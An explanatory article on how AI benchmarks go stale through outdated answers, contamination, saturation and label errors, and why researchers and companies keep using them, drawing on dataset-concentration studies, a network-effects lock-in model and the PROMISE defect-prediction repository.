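# Why widely reused benchmarks can keep shaping research after their data has become stale

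## What a benchmark is and how its data goes stale

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule on which researchers compare different systems. The best-known example is probably ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its creators searched the web and the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures matching a list of English nouns. They then paid online workers, about 49,000 of them over several years, to confirm that each picture showed what the search term promised. When researchers say "ImageNet" today they usually mean the part of it that served in a 2012 contest, in which every photograph carries one label out of 1,000. There is a label for barbershop, one for pier, one for computer mouse, and 118 for breeds of dog. (The dogs are there because the field wanted to make progress on telling very similar classes apart, according to *Datasets*,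 a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning.)

To test a system on ImageNet, developers first train it on one part of the collection, where it gets both photographs and labels. They then give it 50,000 photographs from another part without the labels, and the system outputs the class it rates most probable for each one. The score is the percentage of photographs for which that class matches the recorded label. These 50,000 photographs are the test set, the items developers use to score a system and should not use to train it. If the system had trained on them, it could get full marks by memorising their labels.

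A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores. Yann LeCun kept an early one on his personal website for MNIST, a benchmark he co-created that tests the reading of handwritten digits on 10,000 images. In February 1999 the table listed error rates from 12% for a simple linear method down to 0.7% for the best entry. Researchers call the top system on such a table the "state of the art" and a new best score a "state-of-the-art result". Some of these results redirect a whole field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points, and most of computer vision turned to neural networks soon after.

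The score on those 50,000 photographs is useful as an estimate of how the system would do on new photographs of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together make the estimate sound. The test data must be independent of the system, which rules out training on it. The items must be drawn independently from a single population, the one the estimate is about. And there must be enough items for luck to average out. A new benchmark may meet these conditions reasonably well and later fail them, even if nobody has changed the dataset.

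### Where shared testing came from

Researchers had shared datasets for decades before anyone organised a field's research around them. Bill Highleyman, who wrote a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, sent his data to others by post. The systematic use of shared datasets began with funders who could not tell what their money was producing. In 1986, when AI had a reputation for promising more than it delivered, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded a programme on speech recognition. The programme's manager, Charles Wayne, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared speech recordings, and judged success by performance on them. *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who later called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church also reported that, as a side effect, researchers who had objected to two tests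 a year began testing themselves every hour.

Machine learning researchers took up the habit at about the same time. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began offering datasets for free download. Splitting data into training and test sets was already an old practice, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), but repeatedly using the same split as a common standard for comparison was new.

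Accounts differ on how this fits with the "AI winter", the collapse of AI funding in the 1980s. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) says government funders brought benchmarks to machine learning after the winter. *Datasets* places Wayne's programme in the middle of it, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says poor results on a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark helped cause it. All three could be partly right, since the winter's start and end dates are vague. There is less doubt about the funders' motive, which was to see what their grants had bought.

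Researchers also benefited. Entering the field became cheap, because a well-resourced institution pays once to collect and label the data and everyone else downloads it. A single agreed number replaced complicated comparisons. Koch and colleagues add that a field with such a number can agree quickly on what counts as progress, with less need to wait for peer review or theory. But the number works as a common measure only while researchers keep using the same test.

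### Four ways a test loses value

A benchmark is stale when its scores no longer mean what they meant at release, because the world, the systems it tests, or the exposure of its items has changed. The data itself may be unchanged, which is often why the benchmark has become stale.

The simplest case of stale data is content that no longer matches the world. SelfAware, a 2023 question-answering benchmark that draws on older question sets, includes the question of which country has the most people, with China as the recorded answer. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Benchmarks Age* that a system that correctly answers India loses the point. A question whose recorded answer was right at release but is wrong today is an outdated item.

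A benchmark's content can also become outdated while every answer stays correct. The Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census database, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Almost everyone labeled Black or female falls on the same side of that cutoff, which makes the data poorly suited to studying bias. It remains popular for that purpose, largely because few other public datasets include race and gender.

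Benchmark data can also go stale through contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. This occurs, for example, when a company trains a language model on a copy of the web that happens to include a published test and its answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) rates contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that many newer benchmarks also bundle several older ones, which makes it harder to trace where an item has appeared.

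A test set can become a less reliable measure even if none of its data leaks into training. Suppose a team builds ten versions of an image classifier, scores all ten on the same 50,000 photographs, keeps the best one and develops the next ten from it. The test set has now guided the design, and some of the winner's lead may come from quirks of those photographs. This is adaptive reuse, the repeated use of one test set in which earlier scores guide the design of later systems. Richard Duda and Peter Hart called it "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook.

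A benchmark can also become saturated, which means that the top systems score near the maximum and can't be told apart statistically. The best methods now read about 99.87% of MNIST's digits correctly. That leaves 13 mistakes on 10,000 images, and a rival that makes 11 may simply have been lucky. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with a numerical index and finds that it is high or very high on 29 of 60 language benchmarks.

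A benchmark can age because of wrong answers in its key. They are there from the first day, but their share of the remaining errors grows as systems improve. If a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and no system ever gives the same wrong answer, then every system is marked wrong on those 20. A system that gets 700 of the 980 sound questions right has 300 recorded errors, and 20 of them, about 7%, come from the key. A later system that gets 970 right has 30 recorded errors, and 20 still come from the key, so two thirds of its apparent room for improvement is noise.

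Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's whole test set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, then used these corrections to examine the 1,892 photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole test set.

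Language tests have the same weakness, to varying degrees. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), bad questions or wrong labels accounted for most model errors on most of the older benchmarks, but for none on a couple of them. Flaws can also cluster within one test. One audit of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, put the error rate at 6.49% overall and at 57% for the virology questions it examined (cited in San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, *Deprecating Benchmarks*, 2025).

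These problems often occur together, but none of them implies another. MNIST is about as saturated as a test can be, but its content is not out of date, because a handwritten 7 from the 1990s is still a 7. A trivia test with a tenth of its answers out of date will usually still rank a well-informed system above a badly informed one, because the other nine tenths are still correct. Keeping a test set secret protects it against most leaks, yet Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though they had only four private ones, so this is weak evidence. ImageNet has old photographs and faulty labels, but it still ranks systems in much the same order as newer image collections do, according to the studies that Freiesleben and Zezulka review. Scores drop sharply from one collection to the next, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentage.

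Akhtar and colleagues argue that if a test was valid to begin with, saturation, where scores converge near the ceiling, may mean that systems have mastered the task. This seems to be true of reading isolated digits. People recognise essentially all of MNIST's digits, current systems miss only a handful, and *Datasets* describes deploying a recogniser trained on MNIST directly as reasonable. Saturation is a worse sign when scores bunch together because the test is too small or too narrow to reveal differences that still exist between systems.

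### Why use can rise while quality falls

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. On that definition, a benchmark's influence depends on how many people use it, not on the condition of its data, so the number of users can keep rising while the quality of the data falls.

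Researchers seem to keep using benchmarks after their data has gone stale. Jiang and colleagues found that yearly citations were rising for five popular tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each passed 1,000 citations in 2024 alone. By July 2025, about 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions and 37% of those in TruthfulQA had outdated answers. Citations are a loose measure of use, since a paper can cite a test without running it. The rise may also partly reflect the fast growth of the AI literature. But Koch and colleagues found that research in most areas was concentrating on fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, so the field's growth is unlikely to fully explain the rise.

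ImageNet accuracy is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues, and most people still compute it with the 2012 labels, although corrected labels for the same photographs have existed since 2020. Part of the reason may be that the sets of corrections differ. Guo compared the 2020 relabelling with a newer one and found that they agreed on only 86% of photographs about whether the original label was correct. Researchers who want a more accurate score have to choose one set of corrections, which makes their results harder to compare with those of anyone who used a different set or the original labels.

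A stale benchmark can in principle be refreshed or retired. Refreshing it means replacing or correcting its items while keeping its purpose the same. Retiring it, which San Joaquin and colleagues call deprecation, means publicly deciding that nobody should use it to evaluate current systems any longer. In practice, it is rarely clear who should do either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Rigor and Reality*, a study of AI safety benchmarks, that software libraries have version numbers and deprecation notices, while benchmarks have no comparable way of showing that they are obsolete. San Joaquin and colleagues think some old benchmarks persist simply because they are historically tied to an influential model, as ImageNet is to AlexNet, and that this keeps better alternatives from gaining ground. If they are right, the field is in a state of lock-in, in which people stay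 with an inferior option because everyone else uses it.

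## How research use concentrates on a few datasets

If researchers are locked in to old tests, a few datasets should account for most experiments, and new ones should attract few users. Koch and colleagues looked for both patterns in papers from 2015 to 2020. They used data from Papers With Code, a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and kept tables of their benchmark results. Anyone could add a result from a public paper, and software then searched for other papers that used the same dataset.

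In June 2021 the team downloaded the catalogue, which held 4,384 datasets, and collected the 60,647 papers linked to them. On a conservative count, 3,760 datasets had fewer than five papers each, while eight had more than 500: Penn Treebank, CelebA, SQuAD, KITTI, MNIST, Cityscapes, ImageNet and COCO. Some were already old. Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammar, dates from 1993.

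A count across the whole field can mislead, because translation researchers have no reason to use ImageNet. Koch and colleagues therefore sorted papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or facial recognition, and treated the people working on each task as a community. They kept the 133 broad tasks with more than 34 papers, which left 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers.

### Measuring concentration

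To measure how unevenly a community spreads its work, the team used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if all use falls on one of them. If a community has n datasets and xᵢ is the number of times it used dataset i, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)

The numerator sums the differences in use between every pair of datasets, counting each pair twice. The denominator scales this sum by the number of datasets and their total use.

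If a community used one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each, three pairs of datasets differ by 60 uses and the other three pairs don't differ at all. With each pair counted twice, the differences add up to 360. The bottom of the fraction is 2 × 4 datasets × 100 uses = 800, so G is 360/800 = 0.45.

That figure is too low for a small group. Even if all 100 uses fell on one of the four datasets, G would only reach 0.75. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying G by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, which raises the maximum to 1 and the figure from 0.45 to 0.60. The median for their task communities in 2020 was also 0.60. Other patterns can produce the same value, such as ten datasets where one gets 64% of the use and the other nine get 4% each.

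The formula counts only datasets that a community used at least once. Adding four unused datasets to the first example would raise the corrected figure from 0.60 to 0.83. The published coefficients therefore measure only how unevenly researchers divided their work among the datasets they used.

### The rise from 2015 to 2020

Larger tasks tended to be more concentrated in this data, so growth alone could raise the figures. Young tasks may also have high coefficients simply because there are few datasets to choose from. Koch and colleagues separated these effects from the passage of time with a beta regression, a statistical model for outcomes between 0 and 1. They controlled for each task's size and age in each year, and gave every task its own baseline because the same tasks appear year after year. They excluded a task's data for any year in which it had fewer than ten papers.

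For a task of average size and age, the model predicted that the Gini coefficient would rise by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size to 0.60 would mean the top dataset's share of use grew from about 62% to 70%. This is a noticeable shift over five years, but not a collapse in variety. The team also found the trend when they replaced the Gini coefficient with an entropy-based measure of evenness.

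The study gives good evidence of growing concentration in computer vision but much weaker evidence in language research, the field that went on to produce large language models. In the main analysis, concentration rose more slowly in language research than elsewhere, and whether it rose at all depended on how the team specified the statistical model. When they included all 269 broad tasks instead of the 133 largest, the difference between language and other fields was no longer statistically significant. The team suggests that the slower rise may be because language communities are larger and more coherent, or because text is cheaper to collect and label, but they leave the question open.

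The Papers With Code catalogue is incomplete. It held 58.9% of 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, with much better coverage for 2020 than for 2015. But the papers it held had received 89.3% of all the citations, and at least 86% in every year. Few people cited most of the missing papers, so they are unlikely to hide another popular dataset.

Dataset use was even more concentrated by institution. Twelve institutions supplied the datasets for over half of 43,140 uses, with each dataset credited to its last author's employer. In a looser count of 78,289 uses, nine institutions accounted for over half, led by Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft and AT&T. ImageNet, whose creators worked at Princeton in 2009, probably contributed a lot to Princeton's count, as MNIST did to AT&T's.

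### Borrowed datasets

Many communities worked mostly with datasets built for another purpose. In half of the 133 communities, these borrowed datasets made up at least 57.8% of use. The median share was 71.9% in computer vision and only 27.4% in language. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset designed for generating images. Researchers there relied on datasets such as ImageNet, which was built for recognising objects.

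In more than half of these communities, at least 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use had been made for the community's own task. Researchers kept building new datasets but ran most of their experiments on older, better-known ones borrowed from other tasks. Koch and colleagues do not consider borrowing bad in itself, and some borrowers add new labels to make a dataset fit. But borrowing gives an ageing dataset a second source of users, who may adopt it even after it has stopped being a useful test of the task it was built for.

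### How many benchmarks find users

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used a later copy of the same catalogue to follow 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. The catalogue had results from three or more points in time for only about half of them (1,935).

For each year, the team also classed every language and vision benchmark as new, producing record scores, producing no record scores, or abandoned, meaning that no further results appeared. New language benchmarks appeared fastest between 2015 and 2018. Very few benchmarks in either field were abandoned before 2020, and many more were after that. The count was highest for 2021, but it is partly inflated because the data ended in mid-2022, so a benchmark whose next result came later would look abandoned. Some of the oldest areas stayed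 active. For example, image classification, where intense benchmarking began in 2013, was still producing records in 2021.

Ott and colleagues found that, among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the most used 22% in language and 21% in vision had as many papers as all the others combined. When they included datasets of every age, those shares fell to 10% and 5%, respectively. This difference suggests that older datasets hold a disproportionate share of use, as one would expect if popularity builds on itself.

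The team compared 20 of the most used datasets from the 2018 group with 20 of the least used to see what popular datasets have in common. The popular ones typically served two kinds of task and combined two smaller benchmarks, while the unpopular ones typically had one of each. Creators had set up a dedicated leaderboard for 35% of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference.

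Forty datasets is a small sample, and some of these features may be results of popularity rather than causes. For example, a well-known dataset will attract researchers who work on other tasks. The leaderboard and the famous affiliation are easier to interpret as causes because they usually come early. None of the features the team examined directly measured whether the labels were correct or the content was current.

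### Old datasets in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have changed the field a good deal since both studies. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers over 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to list the datasets in each paper's experiments. The number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022. The collection grew from 16,951 papers that year to 25,538 in 2024, so ImageNet's share of all papers must have fallen faster than the number of papers using it.

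Over the same period MMLU rose sharply, and so did GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. All three came out in 2020 or 2021, but their growth began in 2023. Thus researchers took them up in large numbers only when they were two or three years old. (The 2025 papers in the collection are incomplete, so a flat or falling count in that year would mean little.)

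Companies that build the models have moved to newer benchmarks faster. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the technical reports of 117 language models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only 10 models had a GSM8K score, and only 4 had a score on HumanEval, a programming test from 2021. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was reported for 74 models, and Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very hard academic questions, for 56. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, was reported for 47.

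Reporting was still concentrated. Of the 416 benchmarks named in the reports, only 158 passed the team's filters, which required scores from at least three models. So a field can continue to concentrate on a few tests even as it replaces them with new ones. Concentration alone is therefore poor evidence that the popular tests are stale.

Developers of leading models can also stop reporting scores on an old test while others continue. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a 500-question version of MATH. Indian models show their strongest results on these two benchmarks. The companies may consider the tests worn out, or they may have left out the scores to save money or make their models look better. Whatever the reason, readers can no longer use the published reports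 to compare Indian models with the leading ones on those tests.

Fewer figures exist on how old datasets are when people use them, and most come from small subfields. *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of work that uses language models to help specify what software should do, found that up to 12 of its datasets (19.4%) predated the recent surge in language models. For his bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Dataset quality within a societally impactful machine learning domain*, Fazakas (2025) examined 75 highly cited papers from the main association for computational linguistics. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test from 2016, appeared in 13 of them, either directly or as part of a set of tests called GLUE. But the datasets in papers from the latest two years overlapped very little with those in the longer periods he examined. His sample is small,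 but the low overlap is consistent with quick turnover in language research.

Even so, the best-known datasets last far longer than the systems they test. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked how scientists used 62 language models in their research. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of models released in 2022 peaked after about two. Use of ImageNet in the conference papers peaked 13 years after its release. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies count different things.

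### What citation counts miss

Much of the evidence on old datasets consists of citation counts, which are easy to look up. Jiang and colleagues used Google Scholar's "cited by" figures to count 3,521 citations in 2024 for four of the question-answering datasets they studied. Those figures include any paper that lists a dataset's original publication in its references.

Researchers may cite a benchmark dataset because they ran the test, because they want an example of earlier work, or because they think the dataset is bad. Jiang and colleagues, for example, criticise datasets for their outdated questions, and their paper adds to those datasets' citation counts. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited one of 20 benchmark datasets and found that only a small fraction reported a result on it.

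The surest way to tell whether a paper used a dataset or only mentioned it is to read the paper. Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2021) did this in *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* for papers citing software engineering datasets from one conference series. They found that other studies had used 65% of the datasets, and that a good part of this use came from the teams that had made the datasets. Papers that only mentioned a dataset usually did so to give an example.

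Trišović estimated how many papers that cite a language model also use it. Of 108,514 papers that cited one of the models, a classifier marked 22,504, about 21%, as having used it in their methods. In a hand-checked sample, the classifier caught only 57.6% of the sentences that described use, so the true share is probably higher.

If the same share held for the question-answering datasets, about 730 of their 3,521 citations in 2024 would be actual uses. That would still be heavy use for tests with so many outdated answers. But the share comes from citations of models and may not apply to datasets.

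Citations are even less reliable for tracking trends in a dataset's use. As a dataset becomes famous, more papers may mention it in passing, so its citations can rise while fewer people run it. A review that lists a hundred datasets adds a citation to each, though its writers may not have opened any of them. Researchers often rely on citations anyway because there are few direct ways to measure use. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic computing (hardware and sensors modelled on the nervous system), uses them as a proxy for this reason.

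Citations can also miss real use. *How and Why do Researchers Reference Data?* (2023) points out that papers often name a dataset in the text without formally citing it, which seems especially likely for a dataset as familiar as MNIST. A team that runs GLUE, which includes questions from SQuAD, may cite only GLUE. The references that researchers do give may be wrong. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) discusses incomplete, incorrect and outdated dataset references in work on recommendation software, where a few datasets are also used heavily and many others rarely.

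Reading each paper for its results avoids most of these errors, which is why the Papers With Code catalogue of results was valuable. But it sometimes linked a dataset to a paper merely because the dataset's name appeared there several times. Koch and colleagues dropped links where the paper and the dataset had no task in common, though that would not catch every passing mention. The catalogue was also incomplete. Ott and colleagues estimated that it held about a third of all record-setting results for their 20 datasets. Their sample included only 14 papers with record results, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

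### Tracking after Papers With Code

Papers With Code closed in July 2025, but researchers can still study much of its record up to then. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* offers the evaluation tables for download, along with about 300,000 links between papers and code. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) says the closure destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including historical benchmark tables and links that outsiders had added between papers and code. Given the archive, this may overstate how much of the past record is gone, but researchers no longer have a shared record that keeps growing.

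Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, now runs leaderboards, and its guide *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to download the rankings. According to López-Moreno and colleagues, its system accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its site and work with its testing software. Papers With Code took results from any public paper. The new leaderboards therefore leave out closed commercial models and older research whose authors never uploaded a model.

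Niels Rogge, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, is trying to revive the original site. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and checks the results himself. Xue and colleagues' count also relied on a language model to pick out datasets, while Zhu and colleagues covered only companies' technical reports. Researchers can't simply add these figures to the 2015 to 2020 series, because a jump in the Gini coefficient after 2025 could come from a change in researchers' habits or only from a change in how the datasets were counted.

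## Why researchers and companies keep reporting scores on old tests

Researchers often report scores on a popular test even when they know it has become stale. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art results, partly accepts the objection that everyone in the field already knows how noisy benchmark rankings are, since statisticians' remedies have been available for nearly two decades. But it argues that this knowledge has changed little. Most benchmarks still come without any test of statistical significance. If ignorance were the main problem, two decades of warnings should have done more good. A better explanation may be that each researcher's best choice depends on what everyone else is doing.

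### A model of lock-in

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a field has an old test of quality 1 and a new one of quality 2. A researcher's benefit from using a test is its quality plus 3 times the share of colleagues who use it, because a score is more useful when there are others to compare it with.

Suppose a researcher gets a benefit of 1 from using the old test, 2 from using a better new one, and 3 more from being able to compare scores with everyone else. If everyone uses the old test, each researcher gets 4. A researcher who switches alone gets only 2, so nobody gains by going first, even though each would get 5 if everyone switched together.

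| Share of colleagues on the new test | Payoff from the new test | Payoff from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |

Researchers benefit from switching only once more than a third of the field has switched. That threshold assumes a weight of 3 on comparability; for a weight w, it is (w − 1)/(2w), which falls to zero when w is 1. Lock-in therefore requires researchers to care more about comparability than about the gap in quality between the tests. If the new test's quality were above 4, researchers would benefit from adopting it even if nobody else did.

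The model's form comes from *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), which studies products such as telephones that are worth more to each buyer when more people have one. In that paper, a buyer is willing to pay r + v(y), where r is the value of the product itself and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network of expected size y. The function v flattens out as the network grows, so the first few users add the most. If the same is true of benchmarks, new ones can catch on somewhat more easily. Replacing 3 times the share with 3 times the square root of the share lowers the threshold from 33% to about 27%.

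Buyers in this model choose before they know how big each network will be, so a market can settle in more than one way. If they expect a product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it then dominates. Researchers who choose a test months before they submit a paper similarly have to guess what reviewers and rivals will be using by then.

A worse option can get ahead by chance when technologies improve as more people adopt them, as Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Small early events can lock an economy into a path that isn't necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies can't easily change. In the benchmark model, if both tests had come out on the same day and more than two thirds of the first users had happened to choose the worse one, everyone after them would have done best to choose it too.

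For decades, image-processing researchers tested their methods on a picture known as Lena, from the centrefold of the November 1972 issue of Playboy. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) recount that it became a test image because someone happened to walk in with the magazine.

### Reporting both tests

Katz and Shapiro found that when products are compatible, their users form a single network. The nearest equivalent for benchmarks is to report scores on both tests. Suppose a researcher's benefit is the quality of the better test they report, plus 3 times the share of colleagues with whom they have at least one test in common, minus c if they run both tests. If everyone else reports only the old test, a researcher who reports both gets 2 + 3 − c, or 5 − c, compared with 4 for reporting only the old one. When c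 is below 1, a researcher gains by adding the new test even if no one else does, so the threshold no longer matters.

The old test may still remain in use. Dropping it saves c but gives up comparison with anyone who reports only the old test, so dropping it is worthwhile only when fewer than c/3 of colleagues still report only that test. That is fewer than one in six if c is 0.5, and fewer than one in thirty if c is 0.1. So the easier an old test is to run, the longer it makes sense to keep reporting it. This seems fairly harmless if readers focus on the new score, but much less so if they keep ranking systems by the old one.

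Katz and Shapiro found that firms with good reputations or large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would make society better off. Farrell and Klemperer, writing on switching costs, also conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often. Benchmarks are usually free, so the parallel is loose, but a team at the top of an old leaderboard also has something to lose if readers turn to another one.

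### What authors and reviewers want

An author with a new method has to show that it beats earlier ones. Their scores on the old test are already published. On a new test, the author has to run the earlier methods again, which takes computing time and is hard without the original code. That code is often missing. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 19 of 101 randomly sampled papers from 2019 to 2023 linked to their code.

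Even a small change to a test can make scores hard to compare. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) discusses subsets of SWE-bench, a test of whether AI systems can fix real problems in software projects. A subset may measure a method's performance more accurately, but it also makes the method harder to compare with those scored only on the full set.

Researchers also build up know-how about an old test. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of very specific training steps that competitors on the GLUE language tasks call "standard GLUE tricks". Newcomers whose methods can't use these tricks start out behind, and teams that know them would lose their advantage on a new test.

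Reviewers also pressure researchers to report scores on old tests. According to Dehghani and colleagues, almost every machine learning researcher eventually gets a review complaining that the paper left out some well-known dataset or did not achieve the best score on it. Authors learn to include the datasets reviewers expect. A familiar test also makes a reviewer's job easier, since the reviewer already knows what a good score looks like. The evidence for this pressure is mostly experience, as the team did not count reviews and says the process is implicit and can't be directly observed. But the team did check the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and every one used GLUE.

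Such pressure can keep a flawed test in use. SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that a system could often get the right answer after reading only one of the two sentences. Dehghani and colleagues point out that authors had nonetheless come to see SNLI as mandatory for almost any work on the problem. Some organisers have tried to weaken such expectations. In 2020, one language conference told reviewers that failing to beat the best existing score was not a valid reason to reject a paper.

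### How the choice of test picks the winner

The "lottery" in the paper's title refers to how much a method's success depends on which tests the field happens to have adopted. To measure this, Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of over 55 models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks, and worked out which model would have ranked first if the benchmark had contained only some of the tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models ranked first.

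They found similar disagreement elsewhere. For 32 vision models tested on 19 tasks, they compared the ranking on each task with the overall ranking. The average correlation was about 0.60, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), so a single task put on average roughly 80% of the pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark did. In their comparison on the Long Range Arena, which tests models designed to handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks.

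A method that wins on one set of tasks could well lose on another, so the teams behind today's leading methods have a reason to resist new tests, and readers are suspicious of authors who abandon the usual one. If a paper reports only an unfamiliar benchmark on which its own method comes first, readers can't easily tell whether the author picked a better test or a more favourable one. Also reporting the old score is an easy way to address that suspicion.

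The results are weaker evidence about replacing a test with a newer version of itself. Swapping one SuperGLUE task for another changes the skill that the benchmark measures, and an average over four tasks will be less stable than one over eight. The ImageNet studies show that rankings can hold up well when researchers collect new photographs for the same task. Replacing only the test items is therefore probably less risky than changing the tasks.

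### Companies and creators

Eriksson and colleagues say that companies use benchmark scores as marketing to attract customers and investors, as well as to compare methods. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little reason to retire a test on which their models look good. Flawed or outdated tests often inflate scores, so a company can announce a record without having made much progress. Switching tests would interrupt the leaderboard, cast doubt on the company's earlier claims and complicate its public message. No regulator requires companies to check whether their benchmarks are still valid, so by default they keep using the old ones.

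This is plausible, but San Joaquin and colleagues support it with citations and examples rather than measurements, and companies also have reasons to move on. Once every leading model scores near the maximum, no company can advertise a lead. Few of the recent language models in Zhu and colleagues' survey came with a GSM8K score, which doesn't look like inertia. The spending on ARC-AGI shows how much companies care about scores, but not that they prefer old tests. Companies may also find it easier to coordinate a change of tests, because a handful of leading ones can set the pattern for the industry.

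The argument fits better where an old test still makes a particular company look good. The Indian developers whose models do best on MMLU and MATH-500, for instance, may report those scores because they are flattering or to compare their new models with their previous ones, and readers can't tell which from the published scores.

Companies can also choose which of their results on a single test to publish. *What's in a Benchmark?* notes that teams may try several language models on SWE-bench and submit only the best result, which hides how much the results vary. Teams can do this on new tests as well as old ones, but it is easier when they can run the test many times at low cost.

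Benchmark creators may want to keep an old test in use to protect their earlier work, the software they have built around the test and their reputation, according to San Joaquin and colleagues. But creators can also gain by replacing a test themselves. Dehghani and colleagues observe that a mature benchmark's original creators often propose the next version, as happened with SQuAD 2.0. A successor keeps the familiar name and brings new citations. Abandoning a benchmark without a successor is harder, since the creators give up influence and get little in return.

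### The PROMISE data

Tim Menzies, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, helped create a standard collection of data and later tried to stop people from using part of it. In *Retrospective*, Menzies (2025) recalls that in 2004 he and a colleague, Jelber Sayyad, were unhappy with the state of machine learning in software engineering and decided that authors should have to publish their data along with their papers. The result was PROMISE, an annual conference with a public repository that grew to hundreds of datasets. Many of them are for defect prediction, in which a system uses measurements of source code, such as its length, to learn which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. Testers can then check those parts first.

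Menzies divides what happened next into four phases. The first was resistance. In 2006 the software researcher Lionel Briand predicted that "no one will give you data". In the second phase, people grudgingly accepted that the data had some use. In the third it was "the gold standard", a baseline that new papers had to include. In 2007 Menzies and two co-authors had published a defect-prediction paper with data from NASA projects and all their scripts. They wrote that the paper would be a success if others quickly superseded it. Instead, at its peak in 2016, it was the most cited paper per month in software engineering. By 2018, datasets from PROMISE's first decade appeared in 20% of the articles Google Scholar listed as leading in one of the field's main journals.

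The fourth phase is "a graveyard of progress", in which the data holds back the research it once made possible. Menzies complains of having to review too many papers that rely only on a dataset published in 1981, or on others from 1988, 2004 and 2010. In response, he changed the policy of *Automated Software Engineering*, a journal he edits, so that it now rejects without review any papers based on datasets he collected in 2005. The rule names 14 NASA datasets but doesn't cover the 1981 and 1988 datasets he complains about.

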